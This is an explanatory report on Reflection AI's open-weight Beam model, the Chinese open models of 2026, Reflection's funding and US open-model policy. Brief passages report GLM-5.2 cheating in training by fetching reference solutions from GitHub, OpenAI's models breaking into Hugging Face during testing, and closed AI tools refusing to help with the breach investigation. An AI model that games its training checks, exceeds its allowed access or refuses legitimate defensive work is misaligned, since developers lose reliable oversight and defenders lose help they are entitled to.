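# Reflection AI's Beam and the Western open-weight releases of October 2026

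## Open-weight models and China's lead in them by mid-2026

On 5 October 2026 Reflection AI, a startup in New York, unveiled Beam, its first language model. *Reflection AI unveils an open-source Western answer to Chinese labs* (Capelouto and Gold, 2026) described it as an option for Western companies and governments that will not or cannot use Chinese models. Reflection made Beam available for download on 16 October, a day after Meta released a larger open model called Muse Spark Open (Marshall, 2026, *Reflection's Beam aims to undercut Chinese open models with fewer tokens*).

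*Reflection’s first open-weight model, Beam, aims at China’s GLM-5.2* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Reflection compared Beam with GLM-5.2, a model from the Beijing company Z.ai. GLM-5.2 was nearly four months old by then, and Z.ai had already replaced it. It was still a natural choice because the best open models had come from China since 2025.

### How a model is made, run and sold

A large language model is a very large collection of numbers called weights or parameters. During training, an algorithm adjusts billions or trillions of them until the model can predict text, and they hold much of what it has learned, according to Scientific American's *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race*. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the weights, so anyone with enough hardware can run the model within the terms of its licence. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights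 on private servers, and customers use the model through an app or an API (an interface that lets their own programs send it requests).

"Open source" is a stricter term, meaning that the developer also releases enough code and information about the training data for outsiders to study and rebuild the model. *Beyond DeepSeek*, a Stanford policy brief by Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues (2025), calls that degree of openness uncommon. The press often calls models "open source" when they are only open-weight, and the Stanford computer scientist James Landay complained to Scientific American about this confusion.

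Models read and write in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In pretraining, the first stage of training, a model learns to predict text across an enormous body of writing. Z.ai pretrained GLM-5, the model on which it built GLM-5.2, on 28.5 trillion tokens, according to the company's page *GLM-5.2 & GLM-5.1 & GLM-5*.

In reinforcement learning, which comes later, the model attempts tasks, a check or a second model grades each attempt, and the algorithm adjusts the weights to make rewarded behaviour more likely. This is harder with agentic tasks, such as fixing a bug in a codebase, which take many steps and involve tools. Z.ai's earlier models learned from comparisons among several attempts at the same task. GLM-5.2's attempts ran so long that the team had to split them into pieces, and it switched to a method in which a separate critic model judges each attempt on its own, as *Top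 Agentic Performance, Low Cost* explains. GLM-5.2 also cheated more often than its predecessor, for instance by fetching reference solutions from the code-sharing site GitHub, so Z.ai's engineers added a filter that detected this and gave the model dummy data instead.

Inference, which means running a trained model to get answers, is priced per million tokens, with a higher rate for output than for input. The cost of a task therefore depends as much on how many tokens the model uses as on the rate. Developers call a model more token-efficient if it needs fewer tokens to finish a task. In *GLM-5.2 is probably the most powerful text-only open weights LLM*, the programmer Willison (2026) cites figures from Artificial Analysis, an independent testing firm whose Intelligence Index combines nine evaluations. GLM-5.2 wrote about 43,000 output tokens per task on the index, compared with 37,000 for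 a model from DeepSeek and 24,000 for one from MiniMax, two other Chinese labs. At $4.40 per million tokens, GLM-5.2's output costs about 19 cents per task, before any charge for input.

Most of the large open models use a design called mixture of experts, in which each token passes through only part of the model. Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, divided among 896 "experts", and sends each token through 16 of them. That leaves 104 billion parameters active for each token, under 4% of the total, according to *The Capability Convergence Hypothesis* (2026). The computing needed per token depends on the number of active parameters, but the memory needed depends on the total, since any expert may be called for. Meinhardt and colleagues tie the design's popularity in China to American export controls, which have limited Chinese labs' access to advanced chips since 2022.

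Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model. Chan (2026), in *Why Washington fears China's open-source AI*, attributes some of the Chinese labs' progress to distillation but thinks the gap has become too narrow for distillation alone to explain. In July 2026 the White House accused Moonshot of covertly distilling an Anthropic model to build Kimi K3. Moonshot denies this.

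### What a buyer gets with the weights

The clearest advantage of open-weight models is control, because nobody else can switch off a model stored on the customer's own disks. In June 2026, the US government restricted access to two of Anthropic's closed models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, and Anthropic suspended Fable 5. Customers who had built on Fable 5 had no say.

That summer, an intruder breached Hugging Face, the site where most developers publish open models. According to Nvidia, closed AI tools refused to help with the investigation because they could not distinguish an attacker from a defender. Fierce Network's *China races ahead in open AI* reports that Hugging Face's staff instead ran GLM-5.2 in-house and reconstructed more than 17,000 of the intruder's actions. Running the model in-house also keeps data private, whereas Chan points out that data given to a closed model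 goes to the company that serves it. Anyone who has the weights can also train the model further on their own material and inspect it. Open Source Initiative's *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness* lists auditability among the reasons for adoption.

Customers can also choose who hosts an open model. Few companies run the largest models themselves, and most rent them from a provider. When Willison tried GLM-5.2 through OpenRouter, a marketplace that passes developers' requests on to hundreds of models, nine providers offered it. A customer can pick one that keeps no data. *Qwen3.8-Max Lands With A Bang*, an article on Alibaba's largest open model, predicts that competition among hosts will also push prices down. In the first weeks after release, however, almost all nine providers of GLM-5.2 charged the same price, and most of the seven that first offered Kimi K3 charged exactly what Moonshot did.

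Running GLM-5.2 without a host is difficult mostly because of the memory it needs. At full precision, it takes up 1.51 terabytes. According to dsebastien's *GLM 5.2*, a version compressed to four bits per parameter still needs about 476 gigabytes and data-centre hardware. A two-bit version fits on a Mac Studio that costs about $9,500, but generates only three to nine tokens a second. At that speed, an Artificial Analysis task of 43,000 tokens would take between 80 minutes and four hours.

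Developers of open-weight models rarely disclose what went into them. Landay worries that organisations cannot examine where a model came from or be sure that it will not send their data back there.

### From Llama to the Chinese labs

Meta popularised open-weight language models with Llama in 2023, and many Chinese labs built their first models on it, though they did not depend on it for long. In January 2025 DeepSeek, a startup in Hangzhou, released R1, a model trained to reason step by step, and Nvidia had the biggest single-day loss in market value of any company in American stock market history. Meinhardt and colleagues argue that R1 and DeepSeek's V3 model appealed to users because they were free to adapt, cheap to run and good enough, and that few people thought they were the best models for every purpose.

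Between August 2024 and August 2025, Chinese developers accounted for 17.1% of all model downloads on Hugging Face, just ahead of American developers at 15.8%. In September 2025, Alibaba's Qwen overtook Llama as the most downloaded family of language models on the site, and 63% of the new adapted models published there that month were based on Chinese ones. Baidu had turned to open models in June 2025, although its chief executive had been among China's loudest advocates of closed ones.

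OpenAI responded in August 2025 with gpt-oss, whose larger version has about 120 billion parameters. By 4 December 2025, that version was the highest-ranked American open model on Chatbot Arena, where users vote between two models' answers, but it ranked behind 22 releases from five Chinese labs. The gap in scores was smaller than the ranking suggests. GLM-4.6, then joint first, led gpt-oss-120b by 74 Elo points, which amounts to winning about six votes in ten. Meinhardt and colleagues also list the models' scores from Artificial Analysis, where only three of the 22 beat gpt-oss-120b. They warn that developers can game such leaderboards, and that American government testers have found models performing differently from their makers' published results. At the end of 2025, China therefore had a broad and well-supported lead in the adoption of open models, but its lead in capability was less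 certain.

Chan told Scientific American that the chip shortage makes giving such models away more attractive, since other companies can serve them on their own hardware, but does not fully explain the strategy. Moonshot, for example, stopped taking new subscriptions three days after launching Kimi K3 because demand exceeded its computing capacity. Once the weights were out, anyone with spare capacity could serve K3, while Moonshot continued to sell its own subscriptions and access.

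### The Chinese models of 2026

Between April and August 2026 four Chinese labs released the models that Western developers have since had to measure themselves against.

| Model (developer) | Release in 2026 | Parameters, total / active | Licence | Price per million tokens, input / output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro (DeepSeek) | 24 April | 1.6 trillion / 49 billion | MIT | $1.74 / $3.48 |
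| GLM-5.2 (Z.ai) | 13 June, weights 16 June | 753 billion / 40 billion | MIT | $1.40 / $4.40 |
| Kimi K3 (Moonshot AI) | 16 July, weights 26–27 July | 2.8 trillion / 104 billion | Moonshot's own | $3.00 / $15.00 |
| Qwen3.8-Max (Alibaba) | 2 August, weights within a week | 2.4 trillion / 95 billion | Alibaba's own | $2.00 / $6.00 |
| GLM-5.3 (Z.ai) | 14 August, weights later | 753 billion / 40 billion | Z.ai's own | $1.40 / $4.40 |

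Z.ai released GLM-5.2 in June, though accounts of Beam's launch differ on the date. Willison, writing on 17 June, records that Z.ai gave the model to its paying subscribers on 13 June and published the weights on 16 June. *Reflection AI unveils its first open model, Beam* (2026), a Fortune article that ChinaTechNews reposted, incorrectly puts the release in July. Z.ai's own page lists the model at 744 billion parameters, while most other sources give 753 billion.

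DeepSeek released V4 as a preview in two versions, Pro and the much smaller Flash, which has 284 billion parameters, 13 billion of them active. Both were much cheaper than the American models Willison (2026) compared them with in *DeepSeek V4*. Output cost $3.48 per million tokens for V4-Pro and $0.28 for Flash, compared with $30 for GPT-5.5 and $25 for Claude Opus 4.7. In its own paper, DeepSeek estimated that V4-Pro was three to six months behind the best closed models.

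GLM-5.2 took the lead among open models in June with 51 points on the Intelligence Index, seven ahead of the next two. A month later Kimi K3 scored 57. *Kimi K3 Reveals How A Giant Frontier AI Model Works* places only Claude Fable 5, with 60, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, with 59, above K3, making it third among all models, open or closed. The Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, ranked K3 fourth because the council counted two configurations of GPT-5.6 separately.

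Kimi K3 did not fit the idea that Chinese models are cheap. Its price per token matched that of Claude Sonnet 4.6, and at launch it cost $0.95 per task on the index, compared with $1.04 for GPT-5.6 Sol and $0.47 for GLM-5.2. Qwen3.8-Max had much lower token prices than K3 but generated so many tokens that it cost more per task in August, at $1.13 compared with K3's $0.86.

Meinhardt and colleagues found that Chinese labs moved towards permissive licences during 2025. The MIT licence, which covers DeepSeek V4 and GLM-5.2, is one of these and lets anyone use, alter and resell a model. In the summer of 2026, the licences for the largest models also became more restrictive. Willison (2026) reported in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3* that K3's licence requires a company that sells access to models and takes in more than $20 million over 12 months, counting its affiliates, to reach an agreement with Moonshot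 first. Alibaba set a similar condition for hosts and coding assistants with revenue above $50 million a year. Unlike the version that Alibaba serves itself, the downloadable Qwen3.8-Max handles only text and lacks the million-token input. Z.ai, which had used the MIT licence for GLM-5.2, wrote its own for *GLM-5.3*.

GLM-5.3 shows how much reinforcement learning can improve a model. Z.ai kept GLM-5.2's architecture and pretraining and only extended the later training, using more numerous and varied practice environments. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that the model gained seven points on the index and tied Kimi K3 at 60. Claude Opus 5 led with 63. Artificial Analysis's score for K3 had risen from 57 since July, so scores from different months are not directly comparable.

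The extra training also made GLM-5.3 far better at attacking software. On ExploitBench, which tests attacks on hardened programs, it scored 54.4%, up from GLM-5.2's 24.4%. The improvement was larger than Z.ai had intended, and the company planned about two weeks of safety tests with selected partners before it released the weights. Claude Mythos 5 scored 78% on the same test. Kimi K3 appeared weaker still in July tests by the American and British AI safety institutes. It failed to run arbitrary code, the most severe outcome, in any of 41 ExploitBench tasks, while the strongest closed models, with their safeguards off, did so in 20 on average. Models that are a few points apart on a general index can therefore be much further apart in a particular skill.

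### Who was using them

In mid-July 2026 Chinese models held the top five places on OpenRouter by weekly tokens, according to Axios's *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency*. They came from Tencent, Xiaomi, DeepSeek, MiniMax and Z.ai, and all were open-weight. A month earlier, Digital Today had still found an Anthropic model among the top five, with DeepSeek V4 Flash in first place. By early August Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.5 had taken the lead and the top five were still all Chinese, according to Caixin Global's *Business Brief (Aug. 3)* (2026). The top models were mostly small, cheap ones. Axios's interviewees said this was because most corporate work is routine coding, summaries and customer service, for which a cheaper model will do.

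Vercel, which runs a similar gateway for developers, saw the same shift. Open-weight models processed about 11% of its tokens in April and 62% on 22 August, according to Constellation Research's *Open-Weight Models Are Gaining Ground in Enterprise AI*, which cautions against treating one gateway's figure as a share of the whole market. The same caution applies to OpenRouter, whose figures exclude usage such as a bank's direct contract with OpenAI or a company's use of GLM-5.2 on its own machines.

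Token counts also overstate the commercial importance of cheap models. At April 2026 list prices, a hundred output tokens from DeepSeek V4 Flash cost less than one from GPT-5.5, so a model can dominate traffic but bring in very little of the revenue.

Most of the money was still going to closed models. Anthropic and OpenAI dominated what American businesses bought, according to Fortune's *Chinese open source AI is starting to win over U.S. businesses* (2026). Among the customers of Ramp, a company that tracks business spending, 6.1% of those paying for any AI in July 2026 paid for a platform that serves open models, up from 4.5% in January. That measure misses companies that host models themselves, but self-hosting seems unlikely to close so wide a gap, given the hardware it requires. National Law Review's *Enterprise LLM Spend Reaches $8.4B as Anthropic Overtakes OpenAI* reports that in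 mid-2025 the investment firm Menlo Ventures put closed models' share of corporate workloads at 87%. Menlo invests in Anthropic, so its figure deserves some caution, though it is consistent with Ramp's data.

### The Western open models before October 2026

Buyers who wanted open weights from a Western company had several options. OpenAI had gpt-oss and Google had an open family, though both companies kept their most capable systems closed. In December 2025, Mistral Large 3, from the French company Mistral, tied for second place among open models on Chatbot Arena, ahead of OpenAI's and Google's. Meta had Muse Glimmer, and Nvidia had Nemotron 3 Ultra, part of a growing family of open models that Nvidia expects to create demand for its chips. The investor Tunguz observed that Arcee, a smaller American lab, had begun to appear in OpenRouter's usage figures.

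The newest entrant was Thinking Machines, the startup of OpenAI's former technology chief Mira Murati. On 15 July 2026 it released its first model, Inkling, which has open weights and is designed for heavy customisation. Moonshot unveiled Kimi K3 the next day.

None of these models threatened the Chinese lead. When Artificial Analysis scored Kimi K3 in July, the nearest open model, GLM-5.2, scored six points lower, and every Western open model scored lower still. In August Alibaba released Qwen3.8-27B alongside its much larger model. Qwen3.8-27B is small enough to run on a consumer's computer, and it immediately ranked third among all open models.

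## Reflection AI from 2024 to September 2026, and the label "DeepSeek of the West"

Misha Laskin and Ioannis Antonoglou left Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, to found Reflection in March 2024. Their first product was a tool for programmers. In 2025 the company turned to building the strong open model that the West lacked.

### A coding company from DeepMind

Antonoglou joined DeepMind in 2012 as its 25th employee and worked on AlphaGo, the program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. Laskin was a physicist who changed fields after reading the AlphaGo paper. Both specialised in reinforcement learning. On Gemini, Google's family of language models, Antonoglou led the training on human feedback and Laskin led work on the reward models that graded its answers. These details come from Kosner's *The Race to Unlock Superintelligence*, a profile from Sequoia, a venture capital firm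 that has invested in Reflection.

The founders did not plan to pretrain their own model. Laskin later recalled on a podcast that they had made two bets, according to 虎嗅网's *美国版 DeepSeek 交卷了* (2026), an article on the Chinese business site Huxiu. They were right that reinforcement learning would turn chatbots into systems that could write software and act as agents, but wrong that Western companies would keep releasing open models good enough for Reflection to train further.

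Reflection spent its first year in secret. It launched in March 2025 with $130 million in funding and a $545 million valuation, according to SiliconANGLE's *Reflection AI lands $2B at $8B valuation* (2025). It planned to build an autonomous coding system first and then extend the method to other kinds of computer work. Anthropic had released its own coding agent, Claude Code, a month before Reflection's launch.

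In July 2025 Reflection announced Asimov, an agent for understanding large codebases. Asimov indexes a company's code together with its design documents, chats and task tickets, so that engineers can ask why the software works as it does. Reflection argued that engineers spend more time on such questions than on writing code. Turing Post (2026), a newsletter that interviewed Antonoglou, called the problem real and the product neglected. In March 2026 Asimov's website still sent visitors to a waiting list they could not join.

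### The turn to open models

Reflection's original pitch did not include openness. Turing Post notes that the investment firm Lightspeed did not mention it when announcing its investment in March 2025. By October of that year, Reflection described its goal as "frontier open intelligence accessible to all".

Antonoglou says that reinforcement learning works only as well as the model it starts from. Meta's Llama 4, released in April 2025, was not strong enough, and he saw no other Western candidate. Good Chinese models were available, but Reflection hoped to sell to governments and regulated businesses, and Kosner writes that it could not credibly offer them a product built on a Chinese base. After waiting some months for a better American model, the founders decided to pretrain one themselves.

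They also saw a commercial opening. In 2025 The Information reported that Reflection was seeking more than $1 billion to compete with DeepSeek, Mistral and Meta. The founders had told employees that Reflection could become the leading American provider of open models.

On 9 October 2025 the company announced that it had raised $2 billion. The deal valued it at $8 billion including the new money, according to a New York Times report summarised in *AI model start-up Reflection AI raises $2B* (de Sa-Mota, 2025). That was nearly 15 times the March valuation. Wilson Sonsini (2025), the law firm that advised Reflection, names Nvidia as the lead investor. Reflection then had about 60 employees and planned to release its first large model in 2026.

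Turing Post called the change of plan rational but dangerous. A company that sells a coding tool can earn money and learn from customers while it improves its models. Reflection had chosen to compete in pretraining, where its rivals had more computing power, data and practice. Antonoglou said applications would have to wait until the model was finished.

### The 2026 round and Nvidia's investment

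On 25 March 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that Reflection was in talks to raise another $2.5 billion at a valuation of $25 billion (Khanna, 2026, *Nvidia-backed Reflection AI eyes $25 billion valuation, WSJ reports*). That valuation excludes the new money, which would bring it to $27.5 billion. JPMorgan Chase was in talks to invest through a programme called the Security and Resiliency Initiative. Laskin gave the $25 billion figure in a CNBC interview in April. Reflection's valuation had therefore tripled in about six months, and the company had not released a model in that time.

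The reported rounds add up to $4.63 billion, which matches the forecasting company FutureSearch's total of about $4.6 billion. *NVIDIA大力押注美国版DeepSeek* (2026), a Chinese technology news item from 快科技, gives a higher figure of more than $5 billion but cites no source.

Reports also disagree about how much of this came from Nvidia. Most say $800 million, including *Nvidia in talks to buy Reflection AI or deepen its $800m stake* (Constantin, 2026). *Reflection seeks $2.5B raise at $25B valuation* (2026), from the e-commerce newsletter Shopifreaks, says Nvidia invested roughly that much in the round before the 2026 one, which was the $2 billion round. 快科技 counts $1.3 billion over two rounds and adds that Nvidia took part in two more for undisclosed amounts. Both figures could be right if Nvidia put in $800 million in October 2025 and $500 million in another round, but the evidence for the $800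 million is much stronger. At the October valuation, $800 million would have bought about 10% of the company.

### Renting chips from SpaceX and Nebius

Much of the money goes on computing. In June 2026 Reflection agreed to rent Nvidia GB300 chips in Colossus 2, a data centre owned by Elon Musk's SpaceX. Axios' *Open-source AI gets more compute from SpaceX* gives the price as $150 million a month from 1 July 2026 through 2029, after a ramp-up period. That comes to $6.3 billion over 42 months, the figure in most headlines.

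Reflection may never pay that much, because either side can end the contract with 90 days' notice after the first three months. If those months run from July, Reflection is committed to about six months' rent, or $900 million. The clause protects Reflection if it runs short of money, but also lets SpaceX take the chips back at short notice. At the full rate, the $2.5 billion from the 2026 round would cover less than 17 months.

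In July Reflection signed a second contract, worth more than $1 billion, with the cloud company Nebius. It also runs to 2029, according to 董's article *英伟达重金力捧！“美版DeepSeek”即将发布开源模型* on the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn.

Nvidia benefits from these contracts as well as from its shares in Reflection, which now pays SpaceX to use chips that SpaceX bought from Nvidia. Axios describes such arrangements as common in the AI boom, with the largest companies often acting as one another's investors, suppliers and customers. Nvidia has also brought Reflection into its Nemotron Coalition, a group of startups working on open models.

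### How Reflection means to earn money

Laskin's plan resembles that of Red Hat, which built a business on support for the free Linux operating system. TBPN Digest's *Reflection AI raises $2B to build the 'American DeepSeek'* (2025), a summary of an interview with him, names two groups of likely customers. Some companies are satisfied with closed models but find them too expensive. Others have specialised data that closed models handle poorly because their developers never trained them on anything similar. Both groups would need to adapt an open model to their own work, and Laskin thinks few could do this with the weights alone. Reflection intends to sell tools and services for testing models, customising them and building agents on them.

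The largest version of this offer is the "AI factory". A customer supplies its own data and computing power, and Reflection supplies the models and helps build a private AI system with them. *Powerful open model is set to shake up AI race* (Olson, 2026) reports that hedge funds and trading firms are already eager to build such systems. The term comes from Nvidia, whose chief executive, Jensen Huang, has promoted the idea for years.

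Laskin compares closed models to rented housing, where the landlord can raise the rent or limit what the tenant does. He told Kosner that a large bank would not want to rent what may become its most important intellectual property. The comparison fits the weights better than the rest of the system, because a bank that owns a copy of Beam may still rent the chips to run it, as Reflection does.

Governments are the other intended customers, and by May 2026 Reflection had made three agreements involving them:

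- In March it signed a memorandum with Shinsegae, a South Korean conglomerate, for a 250-megawatt data centre that would run Reflection's models on Nvidia chips for Korean companies and public agencies. The US commerce secretary attended the signing.
- It agreed to provide models for the US Department of Energy's Genesis Mission, a research programme across 17 national laboratories.
- It joined other AI companies in an agreement with the US Department of War covering the department's classified networks.

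Reflection made all three agreements before it had a model to deliver. FutureSearch describes them as memoranda without prices that could add $100 million in revenue overnight or come to nothing. Shopifreaks reported that Reflection had already committed several billion dollars to the Korean project. Such a commitment is hard to reconcile with a memorandum, and it would be an expense for Reflection, not revenue.

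Giving the weights away also limits what Reflection can charge. It released Beam under Apache 2.0, a permissive licence, so a cloud provider or consultancy can sell hosting and customisation without paying Reflection. Moonshot and Alibaba wrote their own licences for their largest models partly to prevent this. Reflection will have to persuade customers that it knows Beam better than its competitors do.

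FutureSearch's median forecast is that Reflection will be earning $60 million a year at the end of 2027, with a range from $5 million to $380 million. A year at the median rate would pay for about 12 days at Colossus 2. The top of the range would cover only two and a half months, so Reflection will probably depend on investors for some time.

### Who called it the "DeepSeek of the West"

Journalists compared Reflection to DeepSeek as soon as it announced the $2 billion round. The New York Times wrote in October 2025 that the company was betting it could create a Western equivalent of DeepSeek. A day later TBPN Digest reported that Laskin presented the project as an "American DeepSeek", though the digest is a summary and may not quote him exactly.

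Laskin encouraged the comparison. He called DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen a wake-up call. eWeek's *Ex-DeepMind Staff Raise $2B to Challenge China’s AI Edge* (2025) quotes his warning that without a response "the global standard of intelligence will be built by someone else", and not by America. The warning also promoted Reflection, which was offering to build that response.

In February 2026 the journalist Heath (2026) introduced Reflection AI in *Inside Reflection* as the lab "that's coming for DeepSeek". Heath thanked the investment firm Disruptive, one of Reflection's backers, for making the interview possible.

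The exact phrase "DeepSeek of the West" came from investors. Shopifreaks attributed it to them in March 2026, two days after the Wall Street Journal reported on the funding talks, and Axios later wrote that, according to the Journal, some investors used it. Neither Shopifreaks nor Axios named the investors. Existing shareholders had an interest in a flattering comparison while Reflection was raising money.

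By October Chinese outlets were using the label in headlines. 快科技 and 董 called Reflection the American version of DeepSeek before the launch, and Huxiu's headline two days afterward was "The American DeepSeek hands in its exam paper". Reflection described itself more broadly, billing itself as America's answer to open-source Chinese AI, according to Capelouto and Gold.

### How well the comparison fits

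The label "DeepSeek of the West" describes Reflection's open releases better than it describes how the company works. Like DeepSeek, and unlike OpenAI and Google, Reflection treats open weights as its main business. Reflection and DeepSeek also both rely heavily on reinforcement learning, the method behind DeepSeek's R1.

Beam's Apache 2.0 licence also gives users much the same freedom as DeepSeek's MIT licence, but adds an explicit grant of patent rights.

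DeepSeek and Reflection are funded very differently. DeepSeek built V3 and R1 with money from High-Flyer, a Chinese hedge fund run by DeepSeek's founder, and did not need to convince outside investors first. Reflection raised billions of dollars on the promise of a model. Turing Post adds that Chinese labs can draw on large domestic platforms and stronger government support, and can raise money by listing on the stock market, as MiniMax has done.

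Reflection and DeepSeek differ most in their access to chips. DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 Nvidia H800s, a weaker chip made to comply with American export rules, and became famous for how much it got out of them. It later adapted V4 to run on chips from China's Huawei, which reportedly delayed the release by months. Reflection used up to 10,500 of Nvidia's much newer GB300s for Beam. Laskin argues that Chinese labs had to design their methods around the hardware they could get, and that Reflection can design its own around better hardware. That may be a sound strategy, but it is close to the opposite of DeepSeek's approach with V3.

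Training costs are harder to compare because Reflection has not published Beam's. DeepSeek's figure of less than $6 million covers only the final training run of V3, the model underneath R1, and excludes earlier experiments. eWeek repeats the popular mistake of treating it as the cost of training R1. The figure assumes a price of $2 per hour for each chip. The chip counts and durations that Constantin reports for Beam come to about 11 million chip-hours. At DeepSeek's assumed price, that would be $22 million, four times the figure for V3, and Beam's GB300s cost more to rent than V3's H800s. Beam probably still cost much less to train than the largest closed models.

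DeepSeek is also well ahead in published research. It released detailed technical papers with V3, R1 and V4, which other labs have studied and copied. In March 2026, Turing Post found that Reflection's blog had two posts, its research page mostly listed papers its staff had written elsewhere, and its Hugging Face account was empty. Reflection has since begun to catch up. *Reflection AI open-sources Beam's weights, post-training recipes* (Deutscher, 2026) reports that the company published its methods for the later stages of training along with the weights. Like DeepSeek, Reflection has kept its full training data private.

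Reflection resembled DeepSeek least in its record of releases. DeepSeek published its first model within months of its founding in 2023 and had released several generations by the time V4 came out. Reflection took 31 months to unveil its first, though only about a year had passed since the funding round that paid for it. In January 2026 Antonoglou told Heath that Reflection hoped to release "the most powerful open-weight model in the world" that year. When Reflection unveiled Beam in October, it ranked the model behind Kimi K3.

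## Washington and open models, from the July 2025 action plan to President Trump's remarks

When Reflection announced its turn to open models in October 2025, David Sacks, then the White House's chief adviser on AI, welcomed the news. According to eWeek, Sacks pointed to worldwide demand for the lower cost, customisation and control that open models offer. The administration had already endorsed American open models that July.

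### The AI Action Plan of July 2025

The Trump administration published its AI Action Plan on 23 July 2025. The text, available in the AI policy database AGORA as *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), begins its case for open models with practical reasons. Startups can build on them without depending on a closed provider. Businesses and governments can use them with sensitive data they cannot send to an outside company. Academic researchers often need a model's weights and training data for rigorous experiments.

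The plan also backs open models on foreign-policy grounds, because they could become global standards and so have "geostrategic value". Chatham House's *Trump’s AI Action Plan seeks customers, not partners* (2025) explains the worry behind this. American companies had mostly kept their best models closed, while any European or Indian developer could modify China's Qwen and DeepSeek models or run them on their own servers. A country anxious about its sovereignty might therefore prefer a Chinese open model to a contract with an American provider.

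The plan's measures are modest. It leaves the choice between open and closed release to the developer. It proposes a better financial market for computing power, so that startups and academics can buy it without signing long contracts with the largest cloud companies. Researchers would also get more access to private computing and models, and the Commerce Department would encourage small and medium-sized businesses to adopt open models. None of these measures pays for training a large open model, which is the expensive part, so Reflection had to raise that money from investors.

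Semafor's *Trump’s AI plan calls for more open-sourcing despite China concerns* (2025) called the plan's support for open models unexpected. Some policymakers had criticised Meta after reports that Chinese researchers had built military applications on Llama, which was a reason to keep American weights private. But officials also disliked seeing American startups use DeepSeek, which was a reason to publish American weights so that startups had an alternative.

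### What Trump said, and what the plan said

The statement that open models "could become global standards in some areas of business and in academic research worldwide" comes from the action plan. FedScoop (2025) quoted it and attributed it to the plan. A December 2025 AFP article in Arab News, *As US battles China on AI, some companies choose Chinese*, paraphrased it and also attributed it to the plan. Neither outlet reported it as something Trump had said aloud.

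Trump promoted the plan on the day of its release at "Winning the AI Race", a summit held by the All-In podcast and the Hill & Valley Forum at the Andrew W. Mellon Auditorium in Washington. He signed related executive orders there and gave a speech, in which he may have made a similar point. "Trump said American open models could become global standards" is therefore acceptable shorthand for his administration's policy, but the press was paraphrasing the plan, which is more cautious. The plan's sentence about global standards covers only some areas of business, plus academic research, and refers to open models from any country. The sentence before it says the United States needs leading open models "founded on American values".

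Trump's best-known spoken remarks on the subject concern competition with China. In January 2025 he told House Republicans that DeepSeek should be a "wake-up call" for American industry and called cheaper ways of building AI "a positive", according to Fortune's *Trump calls DeepSeek a ‘wake-up call’ for U.S. tech* (2025). On 27 July 2026, reporters aboard Air Force One asked him about Chinese labs possibly copying American models. He replied that the United States had a substantial lead, according to Telangana Today's *US ahead of China in AI, says Trump* (2026).

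Two days later, reporters in the Oval Office asked Trump whether he was considering controls on AI. *Trump weighs tighter AI controls but warns against falling behind China* (Sinkewicz, 2026) links the question to OpenAI's disclosure that its models had broken into Hugging Face during testing. Trump said he did not want to restrict American companies so much that "all of a sudden we come in second to China". Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, was in the room, according to The Daily Signal's *Trump Reveals if He's Looking at AI Controls*.

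On 13 September Trump made the same argument to reporters at the Irish Open, a golf tournament at his resort in Doonbeg. *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (Superville and Tang, 2026) quotes him saying "whoever wins AI wins". He accepted that there could be guardrails but blamed unnamed "negative forces" for many of the warnings about AI.

These remarks show that Trump is reluctant to restrict American developers. They do not make clear what he thinks of open weights, because someone who wants America to win could favour either banning Chinese models or letting American companies use them.

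### What a global standard would mean

The plan does not define "global standard." The term presumably refers to an open model that developers choose by default, rather than a written specification like the ones that let phones and routers communicate.

That happens through many separate decisions. A company trains the model further on its own data and writes its prompts and tests around how the model behaves. Toolmakers add support for the model before they support others. Hosting companies tune their servers for it, and chip companies tune their hardware. Each decision makes the model cheaper or easier for the next developer to use. Chinmayi Sharma, a law professor at Fordham University, told GZERO Media in *Open vs. closed* (2026) that the original developer benefits from an ecosystem it did not have to build alone, which is especially useful to a company trying to catch up.

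The model's country of origin may benefit too. Its developers' choices about what the model will and will not output spread with the weights, and its chip companies may gain customers. The official page for *America's AI Action Plan* lists American AI systems, computing hardware and standards together as things the government wants to spread worldwide. DeepSeek's work to run V4 on Huawei chips could weaken the connection between popular models and American hardware.

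A Chinese model that is cheaper to run can keep an American one from becoming the default, even if it is no better. Both are free to download, so developers compare quality and running costs. If those favour the Chinese model, developers build tools and adaptations for it. Fortune (2026) reports that American companies, including the coding startup Cursor, are turning to Chinese open models to save money.

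Washington also affects the outcome when it restricts American closed models. After the government limited access to two Anthropic models in June 2026, the former Commerce Department adviser Saif Khan predicted that much of the world would, at least on the margin, prefer Chinese open-weight models, according to Axios' *China's AI progress strains U.S. alliance pitch* (2026). Beijing encouraged that preference. In a July speech in Shanghai, President Xi Jinping presented China as a collaborator in AI, according to Zweifel-Keegan's *China promotes AI sovereignty and open models* (2026). Chatham House's *China, Kimi K3 and WAICO* (2026) adds that China wants to set the rules for AI use as well as supply the models.

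Still, "standard" may be too strong a word for models that users can replace so easily. Qwen displaced Llama within three years, and the most used model on OpenRouter changed within one summer. Replacing a model takes some retesting and perhaps retraining, but far less work than replacing an operating system. A good Western model could therefore quickly win developers back from China and then lose them again.

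### Kimi K3 and the charge of distillation

Until the summer of 2026, American officials could still believe that China was well behind in AI. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reports that the usual estimate of the gap was six to 12 months, and that in April the government's AI testing centre had put DeepSeek's newest model about eight months behind the best American systems. Then Moonshot launched Kimi K3 on 16 July. Axios reported that it cost 40% less than comparable American models, though K3 was only slightly cheaper per task than GPT-5.6 Sol.

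Investors sold shares in Nvidia and other chip companies. Some officials offered an explanation for K3 other than Chinese efficiency. On 22 July Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, condemned distillation and suggested that Moonshot had also evaded American export controls on Nvidia chips. According to *Trump under pressure from all sides over Chinese AI surge*, an AFP report in The Standard, White House officials said that Moonshot had stolen the capabilities of Anthropic's most powerful model. The Commerce Department was investigating how Chinese companies had obtained their chips.

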